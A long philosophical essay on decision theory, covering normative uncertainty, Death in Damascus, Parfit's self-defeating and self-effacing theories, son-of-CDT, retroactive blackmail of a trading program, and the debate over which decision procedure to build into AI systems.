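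His example works because pressing the button can't make things worse. In the miners case, someone who believes only that she ought to bring about the best outcome still has to weigh nine certain lives against an even chance of ten. Graham's answer, which Smith discusses, is that some wrongs are more serious than others, and a conscientious doctor won't risk killing John to avoid the lesser wrong of curing him imperfectly. Graham says that the "ought" in "Dr. Jill ought to prescribe B" is the "ought" of rationality, which decision theory governs. Smith objects that Dr. Jill ought *morally* to prescribe B, whether or not she cares about her patient. Even if Graham is right, the same problem arises again, because people can be just as unsure about decision theory as about ethics.

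In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) shows mathematically that if the subjective merit of acts comes in amounts, so that one act can be much better or only slightly better than another, and some fairly weak further conditions hold, the infinite hierarchy converges on a definite value for each act in any finite set. There can then be a fact about which act is best for an agent who is uncertain at every level. But Dr. Jill couldn't list the outcomes of one drug, so she couldn't work out the limit of an infinite hierarchy, and Trammell's result is more useful for defending a criterion than for giving advice.

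The alternative is to stop the regress. At some point a norm has to apply to people whatever they believe about it, or someone with enough doubts would be subject to no norms at all. Brian Weatherson thinks we may as well stop at the beginning. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), he defends *normative externalism*, the view that the most important norms for guiding and evaluating people are external to them and apply even to people who are wrong or uncertain about what those norms are.

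Critics complain that "do the right thing" doesn't guide someone who doesn't know what the right thing is. In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson answers with a dilemma for critics who want people to follow whatever standards it is rational for them to accept. The same complaint applies to their view, because a person may not know which standards those are. They can avoid it by saying that people should follow whatever principles they happen to have, but then they must approve of a sincere fanatic. Or they can say that the evidence determines which principles it is rational to accept, but then they are externalists too.

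The argument is strong against anyone who insists that guidance must always be available. It is also compatible with the usual verdict about the miners, because one can hold that uncertainty about the facts affects what we should do while uncertainty about the correct theory does not. But Weatherson's reasons for treating the two differently are partly specific to morality. He says that people who were anxious to avoid moral risk as such would have an unattractive motive, a "moral fetishism", whereas there is nothing unattractive about a pensioner who doesn't know which theory of investment is true and wants to avoid a bad mistake.

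Externalists still have to say which norms apply, and maximising expected utility need not be one of them. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) gives up the tight connection that most theorists assume between acting rationally and maximising expected utility.

### Death in Damascus

The difficulties so far have come from ignorance or from difficult calculations. CDT also faces a case in which the agent knows everything she could want to know about her situation and the calculations are trivial, but the theory's answer changes as she works it out. The example goes back to Gibbard and Harper, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a version in which one city is slightly cheaper than the other.

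An agent is in Damascus when Death tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she will die. Otherwise she will live, which is worth $1,000 to her. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and he cannot change it. She knows his predictions are perfect.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
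| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

On CDT, nothing she does now can affect where Death will be. But her opinion about where he will be depends on what she expects to do. Let q be her probability that she will stay, which is therefore also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. The expected values are then

Stay: 1,000 × (1 − q)

Flee: 1,000 × q − 1

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so she should flee. But once she expects to flee, she should also expect to find Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. EDT avoids this instability. She can expect $0 given that she stays and −$1 given that she flees, so she should stay. FDT gives the same answer.

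Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) replied on behalf of CDT, using a model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms. They held that an agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because its result is itself evidence. She thinks of herself as someone who maximises expected utility, so when she finds that fleeing looks better, she should become more confident that she will flee, and hence that Death is in Aleppo. She then recalculates with the new probabilities, and keeps doing so. If she adjusts them gradually enough, she ends in an equilibrium where the two acts are equally good:

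1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000 × q − 1, so q = 0.5005

Deliberation leaves her with a 50.05% probability of staying, and an expected value of $499.50 for either act.

Joyce concludes that she may do either. Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what she should believe at the end of her deliberation, not which act is rational. *Cheating Death in Damascus* fairly objects to Arntzenius that a decision theory should guide action as well as belief. Joyce does guide action, since "either is fine" is advice. It would be the right advice for choosing between two identical tins of soup, but these two acts differ because one requires her to pay a dollar for the journey. Joyce permits her to pay it even though she is certain to die wherever she goes.

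A defender of CDT could reply that she is also certain that the other city would have been safe. Whatever she does is objectively wrong, as in the miners case, but here she has no third option that saves nine lives out of ten. The deliberational reply also requires her to have probabilities for her own acts. Spohn and Levi object to such probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, so anyone who agrees with them cannot use this reply.

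The case also challenges the distinction between R_CDT and P_CDT. In Dr. Jill's case, the act with the highest expected utility is the same whether or not she calculates it. In Damascus, running P_CDT changes the agent's probabilities, and whether her act is right under R_CDT depends on those probabilities. If she flees without deliberating, while 90% sure that she will stay, she does what R_CDT requires given the probabilities she has. If she had deliberated first, she would have had no reason to prefer fleeing.

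### Guiding, assessing and explaining

José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* distinguishes three uses of decision theory, as Buchak (2009) explains in a review. Theorists use it to guide agents' choices. They also use it to assess how well someone has chosen, including how she set up the problem, and to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires that would make sense of what a person does.

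Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can do even two of these jobs. One of his examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the options are described in terms of lives saved, people tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described in terms of lives lost, they tend to prefer the gamble. To assess the choices, we should treat the two descriptions as one problem, which makes these preferences inconsistent, but a psychologist predicting the choices has to treat them as two problems.

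Guidance and assessment conflict in a similar way. An assessor can judge a person's choices over a whole year, or by what is really good for her, but she has to decide now, with the beliefs and preferences she has. Bermúdez nevertheless holds that a theory is authoritative as a standard of assessment only because of its role in deliberation. He concludes that decision theory can't properly do any of the three jobs. Buchak finds his claim about authority puzzling, because if assessors rely on considerations that the agent can't use, the authority of their standard can't come entirely from its use in deliberation. She thinks it more plausible that a theory can be a good standard of assessment without being useful as a guide.

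If Buchak is right, a defender of R_CDT can offer it as a standard for assessing choices and let the traveller in Damascus get her advice elsewhere. That would answer the complaint about guidance, but the defender would still have to show that R_CDT assesses her choice correctly. The dollar she may spend on her journey also counts against R_CDT as a standard of assessment.

Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, goes further and rejects both the idea that decision theory should guide us and the idea that we should imitate ideal agents, since much of what they do makes sense only because they are unlike us. He thinks that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealised agent decides, and that this is worth knowing because it helps to explain what real people do when their differences from the ideal are small enough to ignore. Feldman's objection doesn't count against a theory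 with this purpose, since expected utility can explain why Dr. Jill prescribed drug B even if she calculated nothing. But Newcomb's problem then becomes a question about how an idealised agent would behave, and answering it doesn't tell a real person facing the two boxes what to do.

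## Whether a correct theory can tell people not to use it

Dr. Jill can't use expected utility to choose a drug because she could never finish the calculations. But some people would do worse by following a theory even if they applied it without mistakes. If the theory implies that they should stop following it, they may reasonably wonder whether it can be correct.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard discussion of this question. Its main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. Under this theory, when she is uncertain what will happen, she should maximise expected utility, measured by her own good.

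### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

For any theory T, Parfit calls the aims that it gives people their "T-given aims". A person *successfully follows* T when she does the act that, of all those possible for her, best achieves her T-given aims. His definitions, lightly reworded, are these:

- T is *directly self-defeating* for an individual when it is certain that, by successfully following T, she will achieve her own T-given aims less well than if she had not successfully followed it. It is directly self-defeating for a group when it is certain that, if they all successfully follow T, they will thereby set back the T-given aims of each member, compared with what would have happened if none of them had.
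- T is *indirectly self-defeating* for an individual when, if she tries to achieve her T-given aims, she will on the whole achieve them less well. It is indirectly self-defeating for a group when the same is true if several people try.
- T is *self-effacing* when it tells everyone to make themselves believe some other theory.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a theory can be directly self-defeating. The police question two prisoners separately about a joint crime, and each must decide whether to confess without knowing what the other will do.

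| | The other confesses | The other keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| She confesses | 10 years each | She goes free, the other gets 12 years |
| She keeps silent | She gets 12 years, the other goes free | 2 years each |

A prisoner saves herself two years by confessing, whatever the other does, so she successfully follows the self-interest theory only if she confesses. But if both confess, they each serve ten years instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent. The theory is therefore directly self-defeating for the pair. It is not self-defeating for either prisoner alone, since she wouldn't get a shorter sentence by caring less about how long she spends in prison. Believing a different theory wouldn't help her either, so the theory gives her no reason to abandon it.

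The self-interest theory can never be directly self-defeating for an individual. If a person's acts make her life go as well as possible, each of them must have been the best act open to her.

The self-interest theory can be indirectly self-defeating for an individual, as it is for Kate, a writer who believes that happiness is all that makes her life go well. Her strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and because she cares so much about them, she finds her work rewarding. But she often works until she collapses from exhaustion, and is then depressed for a while. If she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier, so the theory implies that her overwork is irrational. Yet she would reliably stop in time only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse for her than the occasional collapse.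 Kate can keep believing the theory, so it isn't self-effacing in her case.

Parfit's definition mentions only *trying* to achieve an aim, but Kate would be harmed by a disposition. She would be worse off if she were what he calls "never self-denying", meaning that she never did what she believed would be worse for her. Adams (1989) accordingly counts self-defeat as indirect whether it comes from trying to follow a theory or from a desire or disposition to follow it.

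A theory can also be self-effacing without being indirectly self-defeating. Suppose a billionaire will give $1,000,000 to anyone who stops believing the self-interest theory, and a hypnotist can replace that belief with a harmless alternative for $100. According to the self-interest theory, everyone should visit the hypnotist. People who try to do what is best for themselves will go, and they will end up rich.

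Parfit's example uses lie detectors instead of a billionaire. If nobody could deceive anyone, people who broke their promises whenever it benefited them would find no one willing to make agreements with them. They would do better to become trustworthy. Suppose they could do this only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. The self-interest theory would then tell them to acquire this belief, although by the same theory the belief is false.

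These people need not be bad at working out what is good for them. Parfit distinguishes them from someone who tries to do what is best for herself and fails, like a thief who keeps overestimating his chances of getting away with it. He thinks the thief's case isn't worth discussing, because the fault is the thief's and not the theory's. Bales's utilitarians are like the thief, whereas an agent who runs P_CDT in Newcomb's problem is more like the people with the lie detectors.

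### Rational irrationality

Parfit takes his best-known case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders the man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting his children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. If the man hands it over, the robber may still kill the family to stop them from describing his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that his threat to the others is serious.

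The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and therefore asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to note down the number of the robber's car. The robber's best option is to flee. The man might hurt someone before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he faced before.

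Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory of rationality, but what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit concludes that an acceptable theory can tell people to cause themselves to act irrationally by its own standard, and he calls the result "rational irrationality".

There is no contradiction in this, because taking the drug and encouraging the robber are different acts. But the self-interest theory also seems to give conflicting verdicts on dispositions. It implies that being never self-denying is the most rational disposition, and that Kate would be irrational to acquire it. Parfit answers that the theory gives Kate only one substantive aim, that her life go as well as possible. She need not also aim to be rational, unless being rational is part of what makes her life go well. The theory can therefore imply that a disposition is the most rational one without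 implying that she should have it.

Some people will object that Kate can't avoid acting irrationally, and that a theory shouldn't demand the impossible. If she keeps her love of her work, she will sometimes act irrationally by overworking, but it would also be irrational to get rid of that love. Parfit replies that the man threatened by the robber can't avoid acting irrationally either, since he does so if he refuses the drug and also after he takes it, and nobody thinks this refutes every theory of rationality.

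The reply is less convincing for Kate, because she could stop writing on any given evening, whereas the drug takes away the man's control over what he does. Parfit grants that Kate is irrational if she could stop by an effort of will, but only in a very weak sense, because stopping would be very hard and it would be irrational for her to make it easier by changing her desires.

Parfit treats wrongdoing in a similar way. Clare gives her child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. A consequentialist should say that she acts wrongly. But if strong love for one's children is among the motives that do the most good overall, Parfit thinks she is blameless, because it would be wrong for her to lose that love. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a demon will torture everyone forever unless you take a pill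 that makes you want other people to suffer, and then keep that desire. You should do both. But if you then hurt somebody because you enjoy watching, you are hardly blameless. Chappell suggests that Clare seems blameless because she aims at something good, her child's welfare, even if she gives it too much weight. One could excuse Kate in the same way, since good books are worth caring about, but only by admitting that something besides her own happiness matters.

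Parfit and Chappell agree that the acts themselves can still be wrong or irrational. David Gauthier disagreed about rationality, and Parfit was still trying to persuade him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

### Can a self-effacing theory be true?

Many philosophers would reject a moral theory that people had to keep secret. John Rawls held that an acceptable theory must meet a *publicity condition*, which requires that everyone ought to accept the theory and publicly acknowledge it to each other. Henry Sidgwick had thought that utilitarianism might fail this test, because it might do the most good if only an enlightened few believed it. He added that the few had better then also keep quiet about the view that secrecy was best. Bernard Williams called such a view "Government House" utilitarianism, because it treats most people as colonial administrators treated the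 inhabitants of a colony.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, arguing that if consequentialism is true, it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They thought that accepting this helps explain how people can disapprove of some of consequentialism's implications and still have good reason to accept the theory.

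Parfit points out that whether the publicity condition is justified depends on what morality is. If people construct morality in order to live together, a morality they must hide from each other is a failure. If a moral theory can simply be true, its need for secrecy is unfortunate but doesn't make it false. Sidgwick took the second view, and regretted his conclusion without doubting it. The condition has much less force against a theory of individual rationality, because Kate's standard can apply to her even if her neighbours don't endorse it.

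She might still want to be able to acknowledge the standard to herself. A self-effacing theory can look incoherent here, because someone who accepts it has to conclude that she should reject it, and once she has rejected it she no longer accepts her reason for doing so. But the theory doesn't contradict itself, since a reason to have a belief need not be evidence that the belief is true. Parfit imagines a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The man may be better off with the belief, but he is still ill. In the same way, the self-interest theory could be right that people would be better off believing something else. It is a theory about what to do, so it can recommend false beliefs, including false beliefs about rationality. Self-effacement is still awkward in practice. The hypnotist would also have to make the man forget the appointment,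 since he couldn't go on believing he was healthy if he remembered why he believed it.

Chappell has a short argument that no one should expect a correct moral theory to be immune to self-effacement:

1. Any sane moral theory requires people to avoid disaster when the stakes are high.
2. A demon could threaten a disaster unless people abandoned the theory.
3. So any sane moral theory could be self-effacing.
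4. Some sane moral theory is correct.
5. So a theory that could be self-effacing may be correct.
6. Which moral theory is correct does not depend on which possible world is the actual one.
7. So a theory that really is self-effacing is no less likely to be correct than one that merely could be.

Someone who thinks that people construct morality can reject step 6 and hold that a theory is correct only in worlds where people can openly accept it. The step is more plausible for theories of rational choice. A demon could give people an excellent reason to stop believing that they should maximise expected utility, but it is hard to see how his arrival could make that belief false.

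### Partial and complete effacement

Williams also doubted that a wholly self-effacing theory would have any role. A theory that nobody believed, he wrote, "determines nothing of how thought in the world is conducted" and would no longer be effective. Parfit finds this puzzling. Suppose that everyone accepts consequentialism, discovers that the world would go better if they all believed an improved version of common-sense morality, and arranges for hypnotists to give them that belief. No one is a consequentialist any more, but people have their new beliefs because they used to be consequentialists, and the results are as good as possible.

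This answers Williams only if people believed the theory at first, because a theory that no one ever believed would have no such effects. It could still be true, as an undiscovered law of physics can be, but nobody could use it to explain why acts are right, to criticise a rule or to choose a procedure. Anyone who thinks that a normative theory must be able to guide people will find that unsatisfactory.

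Complete effacement is also risky. The hypnotised population would not know why they held their moral beliefs, so if circumstances changed and those beliefs made a nuclear war more likely, they might see no reason to revise them. Parfit therefore thinks a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep convincing evidence of what the hypnotists did. They would do nothing unless a disaster threatened, in which case they could publish the evidence.

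Effacement can also be partial within one person's life. Railton's Juan rarely thinks about the general good, but he would consult the consequentialist standard if he began to doubt that marriages like his make the world better. Most ethical theories that separate a criterion from a procedure need only this partial effacement.

Keeping a theory in reserve may not be enough when a person's prospects depend on what others expect of her. Suppose a traveller dying in the desert will get a lift only if the driver believes the traveller will pay on reaching the city. The traveller has learned to keep his promises without thinking about his own interests, but he still consults the self-interest theory when a lot of money is at stake. He would consult it in the city and decide not to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. Juan can keep his theory in reserve because Linda doesn't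 test whether he does, although this is exactly what Cocking and Oakley criticized about his marriage.

### Theories that fail when people succeed in following them

The prisoners have a different problem, because each of them does exactly what the self-interest theory requires. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that even this is no reason to reject a theory. His definition of direct self-defeat is slightly wider than Parfit's, because it also covers theories that people *could* successfully follow and still get worse results than by acting differently, even if following them could also produce the best results.

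Critics say that a directly self-defeating theory is inconsistent, because it implies that each prisoner should confess, yet seems also to imply that the two of them should not both confess. Fullhart replies that both verdicts can be true because they compare different options. When we decide what one prisoner should do, we take the other's choice as given, and confessing saves her two years. When we decide what the pair should do, we compare both confessing with both keeping silent, and silence saves each of them eight years.

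Fullhart argues that the theory can still guide a prisoner, even though she can't act on both verdicts. He says she should act on the one about her own choice, because it takes into account her knowledge that the other prisoner will choose independently. He supports this with a story about a dictatorship that controls 100,000 people with shock bracelets. When the bracelets stop working, the people have no time to talk. If everyone takes them off and revolts at once, the regime will fall, but if anyone holds back, the government will torture and execute those who took theirs off. It would be best if they all took their bracelets off, but each of them can be sure that somebody in such a large crowd will lose her nerve, so each should keep hers on.

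Fullhart also thinks that a self-defeating theory can be a fair basis for criticism. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on her paper before she presents it to a prospective employer. He is the best person for the job and could easily do it in time, but he knows that if he agreed, he would watch James Bond films instead and her talk would go terribly. If he declines, Professor Punctual will give her mediocre comments. Given what he knows about himself, he should decline, but the student can still blame him for being unwilling to spend an afternoon on her paper. The prisoners can't be criticized in this way on grounds of self-interest, since neither can ensure that both keep silent.

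For self-interest, this agrees with Parfit, who thought that a theory of individual rationality need not work well for groups. He held moral theories to a higher standard. In one of his examples, which Chappell retells, two parents who can't communicate must each choose between benefiting their own child and enabling the other parent to benefit the other child somewhat more. If both put their own child first, as common-sense morality requires, both children do worse than if neither parent had. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality needed revision. On Fullhart's view, direct self-defeat is not in itself a reason to reject any theory.

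Fullhart's argument concerns only direct self-defeat, so it does not extend to Kate or to the traveller in the desert. Fullhart sets indirect self-defeat aside for three reasons. First, it can arise merely because people lack information or reason badly, while direct self-defeat can affect people who know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly. Second, philosophers usually respond to it by treating the theory as a standard of rightness and not as a decision procedure, which does not help with the prisoners, because they meet the standard. Third, Eric Wiland has pointed out that a theory can be indirectly self-defeating in several ways. For example, the damage may come from thinking about the theory all the time, or just from accepting that it is true. Fullhart doubts that the same verdict suits all of these cases, and notes that Wiland thinks some of them do count against a theory.

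However, the driver leaves the traveller behind because she can tell that he will reason correctly, not because he is ignorant or reasons badly.

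## How causal decision theory recommends its own replacement

A traveller who could turn himself into a reliable payer before he met the driver would get his lift, and on CDT he should do so. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent who runs P_CDT learns that a predictor with 99% accuracy will scan her tomorrow and then fill the boxes. Today, for $100, a clinic will turn her into someone who takes only the opaque box. By CDT's own reckoning, her options are worth:

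Change: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 − $100 = $989,900

Stay the same: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Apart from the fee, EDT gives the same figures for the choice between the boxes. Here they come from causal reasoning, because the operation changes what the scan will find, and the scan determines what goes into the box. She should pay, and she would still gain at any fee below $979,000.

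Now suppose that the scan happened yesterday. Nothing she does today can affect it, so let p be her probability that the opaque box is full:

Change: p × $1,000,000 − $100

Stay the same: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever p is, changing would cost her $1,100, the fee plus the $1,000 she would leave behind, so under CDT she should stay as she is. This holds even though the predictor has probably foreseen whether she will visit the clinic, so that most people who go there after their scan find a million dollars waiting.

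### Son-of-CDT

Suppose next that she doesn't know whether the scan has happened yet, and let r be her probability that it is still to come. Compared with staying the same, becoming a one-boxer is worth

r × $978,900 − (1 − r) × $1,100

This is positive whenever r is above about 0.0011, so a chance of one in 800 is enough to justify the operation. But if she will find out the date of the scan before she chooses a box, the clinic could offer her something better. It could make her take one box if the scan came after the operation, and both boxes if it came before. This is worth

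r × $978,900 − (1 − r) × $100

She still gets the benefit of a later scan, and she no longer throws away $1,000 when the scan was earlier.

The same reasoning applies to any predictor she might meet. If she can install any program in herself at time t, then on CDT she should

install the program π with the highest E(V | do(program at t = π))

The *do* operator lets everything the program causes vary with π, including later scans of it and copies made from it, and holds everything else fixed. People often call the winning program *son-of-CDT*. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, it will one-box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but two-box if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor she would build. Its choice therefore depends on whether the program causally affects the prediction, and the date of the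 prediction is only a rough guide to that. If someone makes a prediction next year from a scan taken last week, before the agent chose the program, the program still doesn't affect the prediction.

Son-of-CDT can vary from agent to agent, because the best program depends on what the agent expects to face. If she expects a predictor to enrich people who always choose the alphabetically first option, she should install the rule of always choosing it.

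Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate the same shift with an agent who plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent can rewrite herself at time 1. A machine copies her at time 2, each copy can rewrite herself at time 3, and they play at time 4. According to CDT, she should make herself a cooperator at time 1, because the copy will inherit the change and she will get 2 instead of 1. But if she misses that chance, CDT implies that she should not rewrite herself at time 3, because if q is her probability that the copy will cooperate, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting 2q + 1.

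Her preferences are the same at both times, and she need not have learned anything surprising in between, but at time 3 she can no longer influence the copy. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with her way of working out what would happen if she acted differently. Under CDT, this target drifts from moment to moment, and an agent should pay to stop the drift, which Son-of-CDT does by fixing the target at the moment of the change.

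### Retroactive blackmail

Freezing the target does not help with predictions that the change cannot affect. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a rich computer program that trades shares and a researcher who can perfectly predict what a program will do if he has its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious, so he releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

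According to CDT, the program should pay once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if the researcher hasn't yet obtained the code, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself today so that it would refuse, because he would see this in the code and leave the program alone.

In the *retro blackmail* problem, he already has the original code. The program can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he knows this. But he makes his decision by working out what the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself, and nothing the program does now can alter his copy. On CDT it should therefore treat the probability s that he releases the virus as fixed:

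Remain a payer: −$100 million × s

Become a refuser: −$150 million × s

So it should remain a payer. If it is certain the virus is coming, it should even be willing to pay $49 million to stop anyone from turning it into a refuser. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects his money. Any successor the program would build by following CDT has the same weakness, because it can't influence the old copy either. A program that would have made itself a refuser loses nothing, because the researcher would have foreseen that too and not released the virus.

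Soares and Fallenstein favour a remedy that consists partly in choosing a whole policy, which assigns an act to each situation an agent might face. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior probabilities and then acts on it. Choosing policies by their causal effects is enough in the ordinary blackmail case, since refusing is plainly the better policy before the theft, but not in the retroactive case, where the choice of policy can't causally affect the stolen copy. UDT therefore also needs an idea it shares with FDT, that an agent should reason as if she settled her algorithm's output wherever it runs, including on the blackmailer's computer.

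### Where the standards recommend different designs

Unlike the trading program's own choices, those of the person who wrote it affected both the program and the copy the researcher later obtained, so by R_CDT she should have written a program that refuses. R_UDT, the corresponding claim that UDT states what makes a choice rational, implies the same.

The two standards recommend different designs when a prediction depends on something the design can't affect. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the engineer before she starts work and forecasts what kind of machine she will build.

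| What the predictor examines | Machine to build by R_CDT | Machine to build by R_UDT |
|---|---|---|
| The finished machine | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| The engineer, before she starts | Two-boxer | One-boxer |

In the second case, where the predictor has already scanned the engineer, a two-boxing machine earns $1,000 more than a one-boxing machine would, whatever is in the box. Yet engineers who build two-boxers average $11,000, while those who build one-boxers average $990,000. A program deciding whether to patch itself against retroactive blackmail is in the same position as this engineer.

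Garfinkel said in the 2019 discussion that it wasn't obvious to him that R_CDT and R_UDT recommend building different decision procedures into AI systems, though he later became less sure. He was right about machines that predictors examine directly. How much the exceptions matter depends on how well anyone can predict the designers, which might be quite easy if a designer has published a defence of CDT.

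### Agents who cannot bind themselves

A defender of CDT could blame these losses on the agent's limited powers. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne make this argument in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) about a puzzle that involves no predictor. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden.

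Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't influence what she does about the others. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, she can have this piece without penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one, so she is still better off taking it. So on CDT she should take this piece, and by the same reasoning she should take every piece. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece, she will have the same reason to take it. She needs to be able to bind herself, that is, to commit irrevocably to stopping.

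Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." They compare Eve to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking the piece. Eve is then expelled, although nobody has advised her badly. They also deny that her choices could be irrational as a series when each is rational by itself. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so a rule about the whole series would give her no motive to refuse any particular piece.

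This defence assumes that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this the Binding Principle. The principle would excuse CDT when the scan is still to come, since an agent who could bind herself would get the million. It would not help if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. Binding herself could not affect that prediction, so CDT would still recommend taking both boxes and would still face the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection.

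Meacham also thinks the principle is false. An agent who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different decision problem. To say that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself is just to say that she would have been fine in a different situation. He accepts the more modest principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could have avoided it without binding, but some theories can keep Eve in the Garden without binding.

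One of them is Meacham's own *cohesive decision theory*, which says to do what one would have bound oneself to do. In notation close to that of the expected utility formula, a policy s has the value

CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(s ↪ w) × U₀(w)

where w is a way the world might go, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's *initial* probabilities and utilities. She finds the policy with the highest value and does what it assigns to her present situation. There is no best place for Eve to stop, since one more piece is always a little better, so Meacham lets her settle for a policy that comes close enough to the ideal. She is then allowed to stop after a million pieces, whether or not she ever planned to.

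Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should act on the probabilities she started with instead of the ones she has now. He replies that the policy already takes account of what she has learned, because the act it assigns to a situation depends partly on what she believes in that situation. If the objection is that a reasonable agent maximises expected utility by her current probabilities, it assumes the theory under dispute. That reply is fair, but it leaves open which probabilities count as an agent's initial ones. Meacham thinks it arbitrary to use the first ones she happened to have, and prefers those she ought to have with no evidence at all.

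He acknowledges another problem with the theory. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere in his local bar but expects to start drinking if he goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory he should go, even though he will probably get drunk. This is awkward for a theory whose appeal is that it helps people who can't commit themselves in advance.

Cohesive decision theory has causal and evidential versions. The causal version recommends two-boxing when the prediction was made before the agent's birth, because she would not have bound herself to do anything else. So although the theory removes the need for binding, an agent who follows its causal version still doesn't get the million in every form of Newcomb's problem.

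### Garfinkel and Bensinger on self-endorsement

Garfinkel's main opponent in the 2019 discussion was Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garfinkel had pointed out that believers in R_CDT don't generally think people should run P_CDT. Bensinger answered that defenders of UDT and FDT knew this, and that it was one of their main complaints against CDT. A utilitarian can adopt rules of thumb and remain a utilitarian, but an agent who runs P_CDT has to stop using it completely, even for deciding which rules to follow, or she will keep doing badly by CDT's own standard.

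This is correct about procedures, since the agent at the clinic, like the traveller in the desert, can't safely keep her old theory in reserve. But R_CDT can still justify her operation, just as the self-interest theory can justify a visit to the hypnotist.

Bensinger thought it counted against CDT that it doesn't endorse itself, while other theories do endorse themselves. Garfinkel agreed that this was some evidence against R_CDT, but he thought it was weak because philosophers don't usually treat self-effacement as a decisive objection to a moral theory. Utilitarianism may be self-effacing, he said, because calculating takes time and effort and because people react badly to those who reason in a utilitarian way. The first reason doesn't apply to CDT, since an agent can lose the million without making any mistakes. The second is a closer match, because the predictor also reacts to how the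 agent reasons.

Meacham's discussion of when a rule recommends itself helps in weighing this evidence. We shouldn't expect any rule to recommend itself to someone who is about to forget something important, whose values will change, or who will give in to temptation. CDT fails to recommend itself even to people without these problems, which makes its failure more significant than most. But EDT fails too. According to EDT, an agent who expects to play the game with transparent boxes should hope that she will leave the $1,000 behind, but once she sees the money, she should take both boxes. So Bensinger's contrast holds at best between CDT and theories like UDT and FDT.

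He next objected to the successor's dividing line. He imagined a woman who becomes a son-of-CDT agent at 20 and later votes alongside people who think as she does. He said she would coordinate with friends whose views about voting converged with hers in the summer after her birthday, but would ignore any similarity that came from growing up with them. He thought there was no principled reason for the difference.

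Garfinkel doubted that she would take these correlations into account, since changing only herself wouldn't cause her friends to vote differently. Garfinkel and Bensinger each seem to be partly right. If she and her friends became alike that summer because they read the same book, her change at 20 had no effect on their votes, and under son-of-CDT she will ignore the resemblance even though it is recent. If they became alike because she persuaded them, her change may have affected how they think, and then it could matter. Bensinger doesn't specify which happened. Garfinkel also suggested that there need be no strange hybrid procedure, but that goes too far, because the change affects scans and copies made after it but not earlier ones.

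The dividing line looks odd from outside. Two agents with the same preferences could face the same predictor, who scanned both on Tuesday, and the one who visited the clinic on Monday would take one box while the one who went on Wednesday would take both. A believer in R_CDT can explain this as one explains why a vaccination protects only against later infections, and can add that both agents ought to take both boxes once the money is in place. The date affects only which operation was worth having. Son-of-CDT would be a peculiar criterion of rightness, but nobody proposes it as one. Garfinkel accordingly said that the ugliness of a recommended procedure had little bearing on whether the criterion behind it was correct.

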